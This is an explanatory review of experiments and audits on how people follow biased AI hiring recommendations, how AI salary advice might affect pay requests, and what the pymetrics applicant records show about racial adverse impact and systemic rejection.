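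In each of four rounds, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). The fifth was plainly unqualified, which helped hide the study's purpose and showed which participants weren't paying attention. Names and affiliations, such as treasurer of an Asian student union, signalled race. ChatGPT wrote the work histories, and 40 other people rated them so the researchers could pick four of similar quality for each job.

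There was no real AI. The researchers decided which candidates got a green tick and which got a red cross. The first round had no recommendations. The other three came in random order:

- Neutral recommendations ticked one white candidate and one from the other group.
- Severely biased recommendations ticked both candidates from one group and neither from the other.
- Moderately biased recommendations favoured one group at a rate taken from real models. The researchers measured how often three embedding models, the same ones that Wilson and Caliskan had audited, preferred white candidates for these jobs. The simulated AI then favoured white candidates, or the other group, that often.

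Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose three of the other four, so they shortlisted either one or both of the white candidates. The researchers estimated the chance that both were shortlisted, which would make a white majority. The table compares that chance with how often the AI favoured white candidates.

| Recommendations | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: participants | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: participants |
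|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% | 76% | 70% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Moderate bias towards the other group | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe bias towards the other group | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

These figures can be turned into a measure of adherence, which is how far people moved from their unaided choices towards the AI's:

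adherence = (choices with AI − choices without AI) / (AI's rate − choices without AI)

An adherence of 0 means people ignored the AI, and 1 means they matched it. For high-status jobs with severe bias towards white candidates, adherence was (90.4 − 49.3) / (100 − 49.3), or 0.81. It was also 0.81 when the severe bias went the other way. With moderate bias towards white candidates, it was 1.05, which is full adherence within sampling error. The moderate result compares overall rates, so it doesn't measure how often individual participants followed particular recommendations.

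### The 90% figure

The 90% figure comes from high-status jobs and severe bias, but it is often reported as the rate at which people follow biased AI in general. The press release from the University of Washington (2025) ties the figure to severe bias, one of the two conditions. Norton (2026), in *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, attributes the result to recruiters, but the participants came from a general online panel. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) gives the 90% figure for moderately biased AI, for which the rate was about 75%.

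Even for severe bias, the 90% figure overstates the AI's effect. Participants chose both white candidates in 49% of rounds without any AI, so about half of the apparent following would have happened anyway, and the recommendations raised that rate by 41 percentage points.

The difference is important when someone applies the result to a less biased system. If adherence is a and is the same for every group, the definition above gives

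gap in the recruiter's choices = (1 − a) × recruiter's own gap + a × AI's gap

GPT-3.5 favoured white names by 2.1 points in Gao and colleagues' audit. A recruiter with no bias and an adherence of 0.8 would favour white candidates by about 1.7 points, far less than one would expect from a headline figure of 90%. Adherence can also reduce bias if the AI is unbiased. If recruiters had the 3.2-point gap that Bertrand and Mullainathan found among employers, the same adherence would cut it to about 0.6 points.

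### Taking a bias test first

About half of the participants took an implicit association test before screening the résumés, and the rest took it afterwards. The test is a timed sorting task that measures how readily someone links two ideas, here a racial group and words such as "competent" or "unskilled". Some employers use such tests in training on unconscious bias. According to the university's press release, bias dropped 13% among participants who took the test first.

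The evidence for this is weak. The effect of taking the test first differed between high-status and low-status jobs, by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.006), but Wilson and colleagues found no significant differences when they compared individual conditions in pairs. They estimated that taking the test first raised the preference for Black candidates by 13.0% and for Hispanic candidates by 12.7% in high-status jobs, and lowered the preference for Asian candidates by 12.6% in low-status jobs.

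These shifts concern which group people chose for which kind of job, not whether they resisted the AI. Two parts of the analysis examined whether taking the test first changed how people responded to the recommendations, and neither showed a significant effect (p = 0.06 and p = 0.62). Participants' test scores did not help predict their choices either. The experiment therefore did not establish that an employer could use the test to protect its recruiters from a biased tool.

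### Which way the set-up pushes adherence

The matched résumés probably raised adherence more than anything else. Participants had to leave out one of four similar candidates, so a tick could break the tie. When candidates clearly differ, a recruiter who follows a biased tick has to turn down someone visibly better. However, employers usually have many nearly tied applicants around their cut-off, and the small gaps in the audits mainly affect people there, so the experiment may be fairly realistic for them.

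Participants also had nothing at stake, since they received $8.65 for about 25 minutes' work whoever they chose. Reading closely earned them nothing extra, which should raise adherence too. But recruiters have other reasons to follow a tool at work. They may have to explain why they overrode it, and they can blame it if they follow it and the new employee does badly. The lack of stakes could therefore make adherence in the experiment higher or lower than at work.

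Professional recruiters might have firmer views about what makes a good candidate, which would lower adherence. But more than half of the participants said they had some experience hiring or managing people, and this experience did not help predict their choices. The four-minute limit probably raised adherence compared with an unhurried decision, although a recruiter with hundreds of applications may spend even less time on each.

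The round without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness might explain part of the difference from later rounds. The neutral round is a better comparison because it came in random order with the biased ones. For high-status jobs, the neutral round and the round without AI had almost identical results, so the order can't explain why participants' choices moved towards one race. Tiredness could still have made them rely more on the ticks in all three later rounds.

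Removing inattentive participants may have raised the estimates slightly. The researchers dropped 345 of 2,300 rounds because the participant had chosen the unqualified candidate, whom the AI never recommended. They dropped another 429 because of an error in the recommendations, which left 1,526. A participant who chose three of the five candidates at random would pick the unqualified one 60% of the time, compared with 33% for a participant who took the two the AI recommended and chose the third at random. The filter therefore removed a larger share of the careless participants who ignored the AI than of those who followed it.

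Other features made the bias easier to notice, which should make people less likely to follow the recommendations. The résumés signalled race twice, through names and memberships, and participants saw neutral and severely biased recommendations within minutes of each other. A recruiter using a slightly biased tool would be much less likely to notice a pattern.

The AI's recommendations still influenced people who called them unimportant. When severe bias matched racial stereotypes, favouring white candidates for high-status jobs and others for low-status ones, it shifted these participants' choices by only 4% on average, compared with 49% when it ran in the opposite direction. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people recognise stereotypical bias more easily. The result is exploratory and comes from a group that made up 15% of participants, so it needs a separate test.

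### Experiments with less copying

Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, found that how closely people follow recommendations can depend on the model that makes them, even when the screen looks the same. They showed online workers eight real professional biographies, without names but with pronouns, and asked them to pick the four people in a given occupation. For example, the eight might be four surgeons and four physicians, with two men and two women in each group. Some workers had no help. Others saw the picks of a neural network, a program that chose at random, or a simple model that relied on which words appeared in the biographies.

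The researchers measured gender bias as the share of women in the occupation whom people correctly picked minus the same share for men. A negative number means that people missed a larger share of the women than of the men. Asterisks mark statistically significant gaps.

| Who chose | Surgeons | Paralegals |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | −6 points | +9 points* |
| Word-based model alone | −16 points* | +23 points* |
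| People with the word-based model | −16 points* | +15 points* |
| Neural network alone | −7 points* | +11 points* |
| People with the neural network | −3 points | +3 points |
| People with random recommendations | −13 points* | +7 points |

People seem to have adopted the word-based model's bias, fully for surgeons and partly for paralegals. They did not adopt the neural network's bias, and Peng and colleagues conclude that the network reduced human bias. The evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests, because the researchers tested whether each gap differed from zero, not whether the gaps differed from each other. There was also a 13-point gap against female surgeons when people received random recommendations, which had no significant bias, so some of these differences may be noise.

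The evidence on agreement is firmer. When the word-based model was wrong, people agreed with it 70% to 81% of the time, depending on the occupation. They agreed with the neural network's wrong picks 50% to 66% of the time, about as often as with random ones. Peng and colleagues suggest that people found the picks of the simpler, word-based model easier to understand, but they did not test this, and people saw only the picks, not the reasons for them.

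People corrected some of the bias in an experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), *Michael is better than Mehmet*. The 260 participants were German-speaking adults, few of whom worked in recruitment. Each saw two sets of eight applicants and could use a slider to change the applicants' suitability scores, which ranged from 0 to 100. For half of the participants, applicants with Turkish names scored 10 points lower than equally qualified Germans. These participants changed the scores more than those who saw fair scores, but the bias explained less than 2% of the variation in how much people changed them.

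On average, participants raised the scores of Turkish applicants and lowered those of German applicants. This average includes participants who saw fair scores, so it doesn't cleanly measure how much bias people removed. The changes had no effect on who was selected, because the researchers had chosen the final two applicants in advance.

Only 54 of the 130 people who saw biased scores (42%) said afterwards that the algorithm had favoured Germans, as did 15 of the 130 who saw fair scores. People who edited the scores more were no more likely to report the bias, so some may have corrected individual scores that looked wrong without noticing that the low ones belonged to Turkish applicants.

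The study also looked for selective adherence, or following advice mainly when it fits one's existing views of a group. Recruiters who did this would correct a model's bias against groups they liked but not its bias against other groups. The researchers compared three measures of attitudes towards Turkish people with the amount of editing for each of two jobs. One of the six correlations was significant, which could easily happen by chance.

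### Professionals with money at stake

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The human resources professionals chose whom to hire from 12 pairs of applicants, and the banking professionals chose whom to lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a timed adding task and played a game in which they decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

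Some professionals decided without AI advice. Others saw grades from either a "fair" AI that didn't use gender or nationality, or a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told people which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen showed how each characteristic affected the grade, so users could see when a candidate lost marks for being a woman.

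Professionals often did not follow the AI. Even when one applicant's grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. Despite the warning, the professionals followed the generic AI about as often as the fair one.

The generic AI still changed who was chosen. Professionals deciding alone favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI, and with the generic AI it became a preference for men. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians. A consistent bias can evidently affect who is chosen overall even when people follow few of the recommendations.

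The professionals' own preferences influenced their choices about as much with either AI as without one. This counts against selective adherence, although Gaudeul and colleagues say in their conclusion that people followed the generic AI more when it agreed with them. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and that they wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

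The experiment differs from ordinary recruitment in important ways. Professionals saw six characteristics instead of a CV, and the job was adding numbers. They had also just written down their preferences, which may have made them stick to their own criteria. Still, low adherence fits some evidence from real recruitment, which a later section covers. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that recruiters on one platform produced lists that were fairer by gender than those the AI produced alone.

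### Equal scores with unequal effects

In *How Do Human and AI Gender Bias Interact in Hiring Decisions?*, Getahun, Shank and colleagues (2025) found that people respond differently to a recommendation depending on whom it concerns. The formula for the recruiter's gap assumes that they respond in the same way. Participants rated a man or a woman for a senior engineering job, and the candidate had a high AI score, a low one or none. A conference poster on the experiment (Getahun, 2025) gives the sample as 600 people and the job as chief electrical engineer.

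High scores raised ratings of the candidate's competence and likeability, and low scores reduced them. But high scores helped men more than women. Suppose, for illustration, that a high score adds 10 points to a man's rating and 6 to a woman's. An AI that gave both the same high score would widen the gap between them by 4 points, and an audit of the AI would find no bias. Getahun and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and the experiment covered one job in a male-dominated field. It also measured ratings, so it can't show whether the difference would change who got the job.

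### Why people copy some biases and correct others

The best explanation for the different results seems to be that the biased recommendations looked like mistakes in the German experiment but not in Wilson and colleagues' experiment. Wilson and colleagues' participants had to leave out at least one of four similar candidates, so every shortlist was defensible. In the German experiment, two equally qualified people could have scores 10 points apart, and participants could make the scores equal without rejecting anyone. Rozado's audit found a similar difference between how the models themselves scored candidates and how they chose between them.

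People also seem to follow recommendations less when they have their own basis for a decision. The professionals in Italy and Germany had just set out what they wanted in an applicant, and they largely kept to it. The workers in Peng and colleagues' study had a harder task. Without help, they were right only 52% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They had good reason to rely on a model, and both trained models made them more accurate.

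A direct warning about bias did not make professionals follow the generic AI less, and participants in the German experiment edited biased scores without necessarily recognising the bias. Training that only tells recruiters that AI can be biased may therefore do little. Letting them compare similar candidates and correct the scores would probably help more.

The experiments also differed in their participants, countries, payments and types of bias, and none varied only the format of the decision. Comparing them still gives a rough idea of where people are most likely to copy biased recommendations. A recruiter who must quickly pick five interviewees from 30 similar payroll managers is in much the same position as Wilson and colleagues' participants. A recruiter who can see that two nearly identical CVs have different scores has a better chance of correcting the scores.

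## Whether a suggested salary changes what people ask for and are paid

Job seekers, like recruiters, can ignore an AI's advice. If a chatbot suggests too low a salary to a woman, she loses money only if she asks for less as a result and the employer then pays her less. Researchers know far more about how employers respond to salary requests than about whether chatbot advice changes those requests, because chatbots began giving such advice only recently.

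### Requests and bids on Hired.com

The best evidence on how requests affect pay comes from Hired.com, a recruitment platform for engineers. Roussille (2024), in *The Role of the Ask Gap in Gender Pay Inequality*, studied 113,777 candidates on the platform, where salaries averaged about $120,000. Each candidate had to answer "What base salary are you looking for in your next role?" Interested employers then sent an interview request with a bid, the salary they were willing to pay. They had not yet spoken to the candidate, so the bid could depend only on the profile and the requested salary. The final offer, made after the interview, could differ from the bid.

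Women asked for 6.6% less than men on average. Differences in experience, occupation and listed skills explained much of this gap, but women still asked for 2.9% less (about $3,830 a year) than men with comparable résumés. There was no measurable gap among candidates with less than six years' experience, but there was a 5.4% gap among those with 15 to 20 years.

| Women's shortfall | All candidates | Comparable résumés | Comparable résumés and same request |
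|---|---|---|---|
| Requested salary | 6.6% | 2.9% | – |
| Bid | 3.3% | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| Final offer | 4.8% | 1.4% | None (women 0.9% higher) |

The gap in bids almost disappears when men and women ask for the same salary. One reason is that 77% of bids exactly matched the salary requested. But the gap also nearly disappears among the other bids, where employers chose their own figure.

This comparison doesn't prove that lower requests caused the lower bids. Roussille points out that the apparent reward for experience also shrinks to almost nothing once the calculation includes the requested salary. Employers value experience, and experienced engineers ask for more because they know this, so it's unlikely that they earn more only because they ask for more. Requests might also reflect differences between men and women that the résumé data miss.

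### A number already in the box

A change to Hired.com in mid-2018 provided a better test. Until then, the box for the requested salary was empty. The site began to fill it in for some candidates with the median bid over the previous 12 months for people with the same job title, location and experience. Candidates could type over this number. Hired.com did not tell employers about the change, so their only reason to alter their bids was that they were seeing different requests.

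Roussille compared San Francisco software engineers who created or updated a profile before the change with those who did so after it, more than 40,000 candidates in all. Women's requests rose by 3.2%, while men's stayed about the same. Employers' bids rose by 2.6% for women and hardly at all for men. Women had been asking for 2.9% less than comparable men and now asked for 0.6% more. The bids they received went from 2.5% lower than men's to 0.3% higher. From these shifts, Roussille estimates that a 1% higher request led to a 0.91% higher bid.

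The evidence on final offers is much weaker because there were only 2,476 of them in this group. Women's shortfall fell from 1.8% to about zero, but the 95% confidence interval for the change in women's offers relative to men's runs from about -5% to +9%. According to the paper's abstract, the change closed the gap in final offers. That is the best estimate, but the data are also consistent with no effect.

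Roussille's preferred explanation is that women had underestimated the market rate and corrected their estimates after seeing the suggested median. They don't seem to have just left that number in place, since their requests did not cluster at it. Candidates could already see a chart of salaries on the platform, but it was hard to read. A single clear figure seems to have influenced them in a way the chart had not, and many people want the same kind of figure from a chatbot.

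This natural experiment is close to the question about AI advice, because a computer showed real job seekers a suggested salary and real employers changed their bids. The main difference is that men and women with the same job title, location and experience saw the same number, which closed a gap, whereas a biased chatbot would open one by giving them different numbers. People may also be more willing to raise a request on a computer's advice than to lower one, and may trust a platform's own data more than a chatbot's estimate.

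Hired.com also required candidates to state a desired salary before companies could bid, but not all hiring works this way. In a 2019 survey that Roussille cites, 55% of US workers earning more than $68,000 said that an employer had asked for their desired salary during recruitment. An employer that never asks, or that makes the first offer, has less opportunity to base its offer on the candidate's number.

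### How far a request moves an offer

Negotiation researchers call it "anchoring" when an opening figure pulls the settlement towards it. Chotiputsilp, Kim and Van Effenterre (2026), in *Negotiation, Employer Demand, and Gender Disparities*, measured this effect with 493 recruiters and human resources professionals in the United States and Canada. Each reviewed 16 software engineers who had countered an informal offer of $130,000. The researchers randomly varied the candidate's gender and the size of the counteroffer.

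Counteroffers above the company's target range were about $28,000 higher than the others, and recruiters responded by recommending salaries about $14,600 higher, or about half the difference. The effect was much the same for men and women. The negotiations were invented, so the recommended salaries were never paid.

Opening figures in a negotiation also influence LLMs. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, a 2026 paper, LLM buyers generally paid more for a camera when the seller opened at $550 instead of $520. An employer that let an LLM negotiate pay might see the same effect, though a camera sale is a poor test of how LLMs negotiate salaries.

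Some economists doubt that workers can do much about unequal pay by asking for more. Tadjfar and Wang, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a model in which a few discriminatory firms lead every firm to make low offers to women, because each firm expects the others to offer women less and so has little need to offer more. In the model, women can't close this gap by changing their own behaviour. In an experiment with recruiters, they found that firms did expect other firms to offer women less. The results from Hired.com are hard to reconcile with a strong version of this argument, since bids to women rose when they asked for more. The argument may apply better where the employer names a figure first.

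### When asking has a cost

A lower suggestion could be good advice if employers penalise people who ask for more. In *Social Incentives for Gender Differences in the Propensity to Initiate Negotiations* (2007), Bowles, Babcock and Lai had participants judge job candidates who either accepted an offer or tried to improve it. When participants read about the candidates, they penalised women more than men for negotiating. When they watched videos, male participants again penalised women more, while female participants penalised both sexes.

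Social class can have a similar effect. MIT Sloan's *Who benefits from negotiating?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,133 human resources professionals assessed a fictitious candidate whose résumé and interview transcript suggested a higher- or lower-class background. They considered him less cooperative if he negotiated. This effect was stronger when his background seemed lower-class, and it led to lower hiring evaluations.

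Both experiments compared people who negotiated with people who didn't, but the salary audits mostly found differences of 1% to 4% in the amount people were advised to ask for. If the payroll manager asks for $88,000 instead of $90,000, she is still negotiating, so she would probably face most of the penalty and gain less.

The evidence on how larger requests affect candidates' chances is mixed. On Hired.com, women received slightly more bids after they raised their requests, though the difference could be due to chance. Their chance of a final offer didn't measurably change, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a drop of about one percentage point from an average of 9%. Roussille suggests that employers treat a higher request as a sign of quality, up to a point. Engineers were also scarce at the time, and women had only raised their requests to about the level of men's. With a bigger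 increase or a weaker job market, women might have received fewer bids or offers.

Chotiputsilp and colleagues found that recruiters responded differently to counteroffers from women and men. Recruiters recommended rejecting 7.7% of candidates with lower counteroffers and 12.1% of those with higher ones, and the increase was steeper for women. They also rated men's skills more highly when the men asked for more, but did not do the same for women. The researchers estimate from a model fitted to these responses that the best counteroffer to the $130,000 offer was about $146,000 for a woman and between $157,000 and $168,000 for a man.

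By that estimate, a chatbot that told a woman to ask for less than a man would be giving her sound advice, even though it would be adapting to the recruiters' bias. The estimate deserves some caution because the recruiters lost nothing if they turned down a good engineer. But it means that equal suggestions do not always serve men and women equally well.

Candidates may overestimate the most serious risk of negotiating, which is that the employer will withdraw the offer. A 2024 literature review cited in the UCLA Anderson Review found that managers do this far less often than candidates believe. A chatbot that tells a nervous candidate to ask for less could therefore reinforce a mistaken fear.

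### From the advice to the request

No published experiment appears to have given men and women different AI salary advice and then recorded what they asked for or earned in a real job. Born and colleagues left that question to future research. The closest experiments either test other kinds of advice or do not measure real salaries.

Other kinds of advice can change whether people negotiate. *Pushing the Envelope* (Cullen, Pakzad-Hurson and Perez-Truglia, 2025) reports two field experiments with more than 3,100 US technology job seekers. Some received a short message encouraging them to negotiate, with figures on how many people try and how many succeed. The message raised the share who negotiated from 53.7% to 61.0% and the share who got a better offer from 30.3% to 36.8%, so most of the extra attempts must have succeeded.

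A discount of more than 80% on a human negotiation coach had no such effect. Few people wanted the coaching at first, so the researchers recruited a second group that was more interested. In that group, the discount raised the share who hired a coach by 24 percentage points but did not significantly raise the share who negotiated. Most of those who wanted a coach would probably have negotiated anyway. The study didn't vary the salary that people were advised to request, so it can't show whether suggesting a lower salary would lead them to ask for less.

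The effect of such information on the gender gap is uncertain. The encouraging message worked about three times as well for women as for men, although the estimates for women are imprecise. In *Gender Differences in Negotiations and Labor Market Outcomes*, business students at Boston University learned about the gender gap in negotiation among their peers and how much negotiators gained. This changed what the students did in real negotiations, especially the men.

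Experiments with AI coaches have mostly measured how people feel. *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (2025) compared a purpose-built AI coach, ChatGPT and a handbook among 267 people, and focused on their psychological readiness. In a pilot for *ACE* (2024), an AI coaching system, 96 people bargained with a chatbot over a used car, and about half of them got feedback from the coach. The researchers then asked participants whether they thought they had improved.

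Some experiments did record decisions, including a bargaining game in *Choose Your Agent* (2026). People who used an AI advisor accepted 40.3% of the offers they received, compared with 49.8% for people who could have used it but didn't. The advice may have made them hold out for more, but players chose whether to use the advisor, so those who did may already have been tougher negotiators.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) suggests that people may not act on advice they like. The researchers entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another person, and others did not discuss it. Neither kind of advice changed how much they gave. Salary advice may have more influence, because people usually know how generous they want to be but may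 have little idea what a payroll manager earns.

In two experiments at York University in Toronto, described in *Examining the Role of Gender in Reactions to AI-Augmentation in Negotiation*, Bahmani (2026) told some participants that the other side in a negotiation had trained with AI and might have its help. In the first experiment, business students negotiated a deal between a chip company and a phone manufacturer, and none of their opponents used AI. Women who thought they faced an AI-trained opponent scored an average of 94 points out of a possible 160, compared with 112 for other women. They had also planned lower opening offers. Men's results differed slightly in the opposite direction.

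These results come from only 115 students in four groups, and Bahmani describes the support from the two experiments together as partial. The experiments don't test AI advice, since nobody received any, but they raise the possibility that a woman might ask for less simply because she knows the employer uses AI, even if the AI is unbiased.

### How much of the difference reaches the salary

Pass-through is the share of a difference in suggested salary that ends up in the salary paid. It combines the two steps:

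pass-through = share of the difference that reaches the request × share of the request that reaches pay

On Hired.com, a 1% higher request was associated with a 0.71% higher final offer among candidates with comparable résumés. Suppose a chatbot tells a female payroll manager to ask for $88,000 when it would have told a man to ask for $90,000. If she follows the advice exactly, she asks for 2.2% less, and at the Hired.com ratio her salary would be about 1.6% lower. If the company would otherwise have paid $90,000, she loses about $1,420 a year, or 71% of the $2,000 difference in the advice.

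If she also considers what a friend earns and asks for $89,000, her request reflects only half of the difference, and she loses about $710. The table repeats the calculation using the recruiters' response in Chotiputsilp and colleagues' experiment, where each extra dollar requested raised the recommended salary by about 52 cents.

| Share of the $2,000 difference that reaches her request | Yearly loss at 0.52 | Yearly loss at 0.71 |
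|---|---|---|
| All | $1,040 | $1,420 |
| Half | $520 | $710 |
| A quarter | $260 | $355 |
| None | $0 | $0 |

The shares in the first column are invented, because nobody has measured them for biased AI advice. The 0.71 may be too high, since better engineers probably both ask for more and get more. It also comes from a market where pay is unusually flexible. Only 2.4% of the jobs on Hired.com had the same bid for every candidate. A company with a fixed salary for payroll managers would have a pass-through of zero, whatever its applicants asked for.

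These losses are relative to unbiased advice, and even biased advice can leave a woman better paid than no advice would. Suppose the company offers her $85,000 and meets any reasonable request halfway. She would have accepted without the chatbot, but on its advice she asks for $88,000 and gets $86,500, while a man who asks for $90,000 gets $87,500. The biased advice raises her pay by $1,500 but leaves it $1,000 below his.

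## Records of deployed hiring and pay systems

Records from deployed systems show what happened to real applicants, whereas most of the audits and experiments used invented ones. The largest set that independent researchers have studied comes from pymetrics, the vendor that screens applicants with online games. Bommasani and colleagues analysed 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. About half of the employers had revenues above $5 billion a year. pymetrics provided the data voluntarily and could require the researchers to remove confidential information, but it could not block or edit their findings.

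### How pymetrics scored applicants

pymetrics built its models from the play of each client's own staff. At least 50 people who already did the job played the games, which measure traits such as altruism, planning ability and willingness to take risks. The model then learned to distinguish their play from that of people picked at random from pymetrics' database. Applicants who played like the current staff scored closer to 1, and those who played like the random group scored closer to 0. The score therefore measures how closely someone resembles the existing staff, which is only an indirect guide to how well that person would do the job.

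Some employers saw finer grades, such as "highly recommend", but the researchers used only the split at 0.5 between "recommend" and "do not recommend". They treated "do not recommend" as a rejection because recruiters could hardly read thousands of applications for each position. This assumption is reasonable, but they had no record of what employers did next. They cite research on smaller applicant pools in which applicants ranked in the bottom half still made the shortlist 18% to 31% of the time.

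### Testing each position for adverse impact

For each position, let s₁ be the share of one racial group that the model recommended and s₂ the share of the group with the highest rate. The two groups have n₁ and n₂ applicants, and p is the share recommended in both groups together. The position shows adverse impact if it meets two conditions:

s₁ / s₂ < 0.8

z = (s₂ − s₁) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)) ≥ 1.96

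The first is the four-fifths rule, and the second is the test of statistical significance.

Bommasani and colleagues ran this test on every position with at least 30 applicants who had stated their race. To allow for the number of tests, they applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which is designed to limit the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%. The correction reduced the number of positions flagged for adverse impact against Black applicants from 136 to 82.

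| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Ratio to white rate | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |

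Every pooled ratio is well above 0.8, but about one position in ten fails for Black applicants and one in twenty for Asian applicants.

The test compares each group with whichever group did best at that position, and the best group's result is often slightly inflated by chance, which could produce some extra false alarms. But the same test flagged only 0.8% of positions for Hispanic applicants, who were about as numerous as Black applicants, so chance can't explain most of the 10.6% flagged for Black applicants.

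### How pooling hides a gap

Suppose a vendor screens for two jobs, with these invented results:

| Job | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Black rate / white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analyst | 200 of 400 (50%) | 35 of 100 (35%) | 0.70 |
| Warehouse worker | 60 of 100 (60%) | 260 of 400 (65%) | 1.08 |
| Both jobs pooled | 260 of 500 (52%) | 295 of 500 (59%) | 1.13 |

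The analyst job shows adverse impact against Black applicants, with an impact ratio of 0.70 and a z of about 2.7. Yet Black applicants do better than white applicants in the pooled figures. This is partly because they did better in the warehouse job, and partly because most of them applied for that job, where applicants were more likely to pass. Either reason alone would have been enough to hide the adverse impact in the analyst job.

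Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary, also uses warehouse and finance jobs to explain pooling. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, that this was roughly the pattern they found. The published counts suggest that dilution also mattered. Only four positions showed adverse impact against white applicants, so large gaps in the opposite direction were rare. Most positions had a smaller gap or none, and averaging them with the 82 positions made the overall figure look acceptable.

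The position-level result is more useful to applicants, because someone the model rejects for an analyst job gains nothing from other people getting warehouse work. Adverse impact against Black applicants was also more common in some professional jobs. Where the records gave an occupation, it appeared in 8 of 48 computing and mathematical positions (16.7%) and 16 of 115 business and finance positions (13.9%), but in only 2 of 64 sales positions (3.1%).

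### How many people lost a recommendation

Black applicants sent 39,986 applications, 25.87% of their total, to positions with adverse impact against them. The corresponding figures for Asian applicants were 115,317 and 14.74%. Headlines in Lichtenberg's *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (2026) and Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* (2026) apply the first percentage to Black applicants, although it is a share of applications. A higher share of Black applicants, 30.7%, applied to at least one position with adverse impact against them.

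Neither figure is the share of applicants who lost out, because the models recommended many of the Black applicants for these positions and would have turned down others under any fair standard. Bommasani and colleagues therefore calculated how many more applications would have been recommended if each group had matched the rate of the most recommended group. They found 11,513 more for Black applicants (7.5% of that group's applications) and 29,320 more for Asian applicants (3.8%).

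The average gap for Black applicants at these positions was about 29 percentage points (11,513 divided by 39,986), far larger than the 12-point gap that was the largest Karvonen and Marks found in their tests on LLMs. The two aren't directly comparable, since Karvonen and Marks changed only the cue to identity, while the pymetrics figure compares different people who played the games differently and covers only the positions that failed the test. Still, a system that receives no names can evidently produce larger differences between groups than an LLM that does.

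There was little sign of a similar problem for gender. The models recommended 55.1% of women and 55.7% of men, and 17 positions (1.8%) showed adverse impact against women. Those positions received 0.6% of women's applications.

Nobody knows what caused the racial gaps. Bana told Smith that the researchers had no causal evidence, but guessed that some ways of playing the games act as a proxy for race. One game measures willingness to take risks by having people pop balloons, and people who have been poor may treat risk differently. Bana also suspects that many clients' existing staff were not very diverse. If so, a model that selects people like them could reproduce the imbalance without using race.

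About 60% of applicants had no race on record, partly because some employers did not let pymetrics ask. Bommasani and colleagues expect their totals to be too low as a result, since they could not count affected people whose race they didn't know. That seems right, but the percentages could be too high or too low, depending on how the employers and applicants without race data differ from the rest.

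Many applicants also lived outside the United States. Only 16% listed it as their country, though more than half listed no country, and the most common city was London. When a position recruits in several countries, differences between those countries might explain part of a gap between racial groups. The four-fifths rule is a US standard, so a position that fails it wouldn't necessarily interest a US regulator. Even where US law applies, adverse impact can start an investigation but doesn't by itself make the employer's conduct illegal.

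### Rejections everywhere

The records also show that 10% of people with four applications and 4% of those with ten were systemically rejected, meaning they received a "do not recommend" for every position they applied to.

Some applicants would be rejected for every position they applied to even if each decision were independent. At the average rejection rate of 41.8%, this would happen to about 3% of people who applied to four positions (0.418⁴) and about 0.02% of those who applied to ten (0.418¹⁰). These estimates are rough because rejection rates varied between positions. Bommasani and colleagues used each position's own rejection rate and found that more people were rejected every time than independent decisions would produce, whatever the number of applications.

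The figure for ten applications is based on only the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, so 4% is about 21 people, though independent decisions would probably have produced fewer than one. About 84% of applicants appear in the records only once. The records also cover only pymetrics' clients, so someone they all rejected may have found work elsewhere.

An earlier section calculated a much higher rate of systemic rejection for employers that share a single model. Few pymetrics applicants encountered the same model at two companies. More often, their applications were linked because pymetrics stored each person's results and reused them for up to 330 days. Two employers with different models could therefore be judging an applicant on the same session of games.

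But competent recruiters would also tend to agree about weak candidates. To find out whether ordinary hiring produces the same pattern, Bommasani and colleagues examined Kline and colleagues' experiment with large US employers. The rate of systemic rejection in that experiment closely matched the rate expected if employers decided independently.

This comparison doesn't show how much of the excess systemic rejection comes from relying on one vendor. Kline and colleagues invented applicants who were about equally attractive, so there were no consistently weak ones for employers to agree on rejecting. Real applicants would probably show some excess even if separate recruiters assessed them. Bommasani and colleagues also had to treat similar résumés with different addresses as one person.

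People who find a job usually stop applying, so those with ten applications are likely to include more people whom employers kept rejecting. To avoid this problem, the researchers ran a simulation in which they drew 1,000 applicants at random and had pymetrics run them through 495 models. This gave usable results for 939 applicants, each of whom was recommended by at least 52 models.

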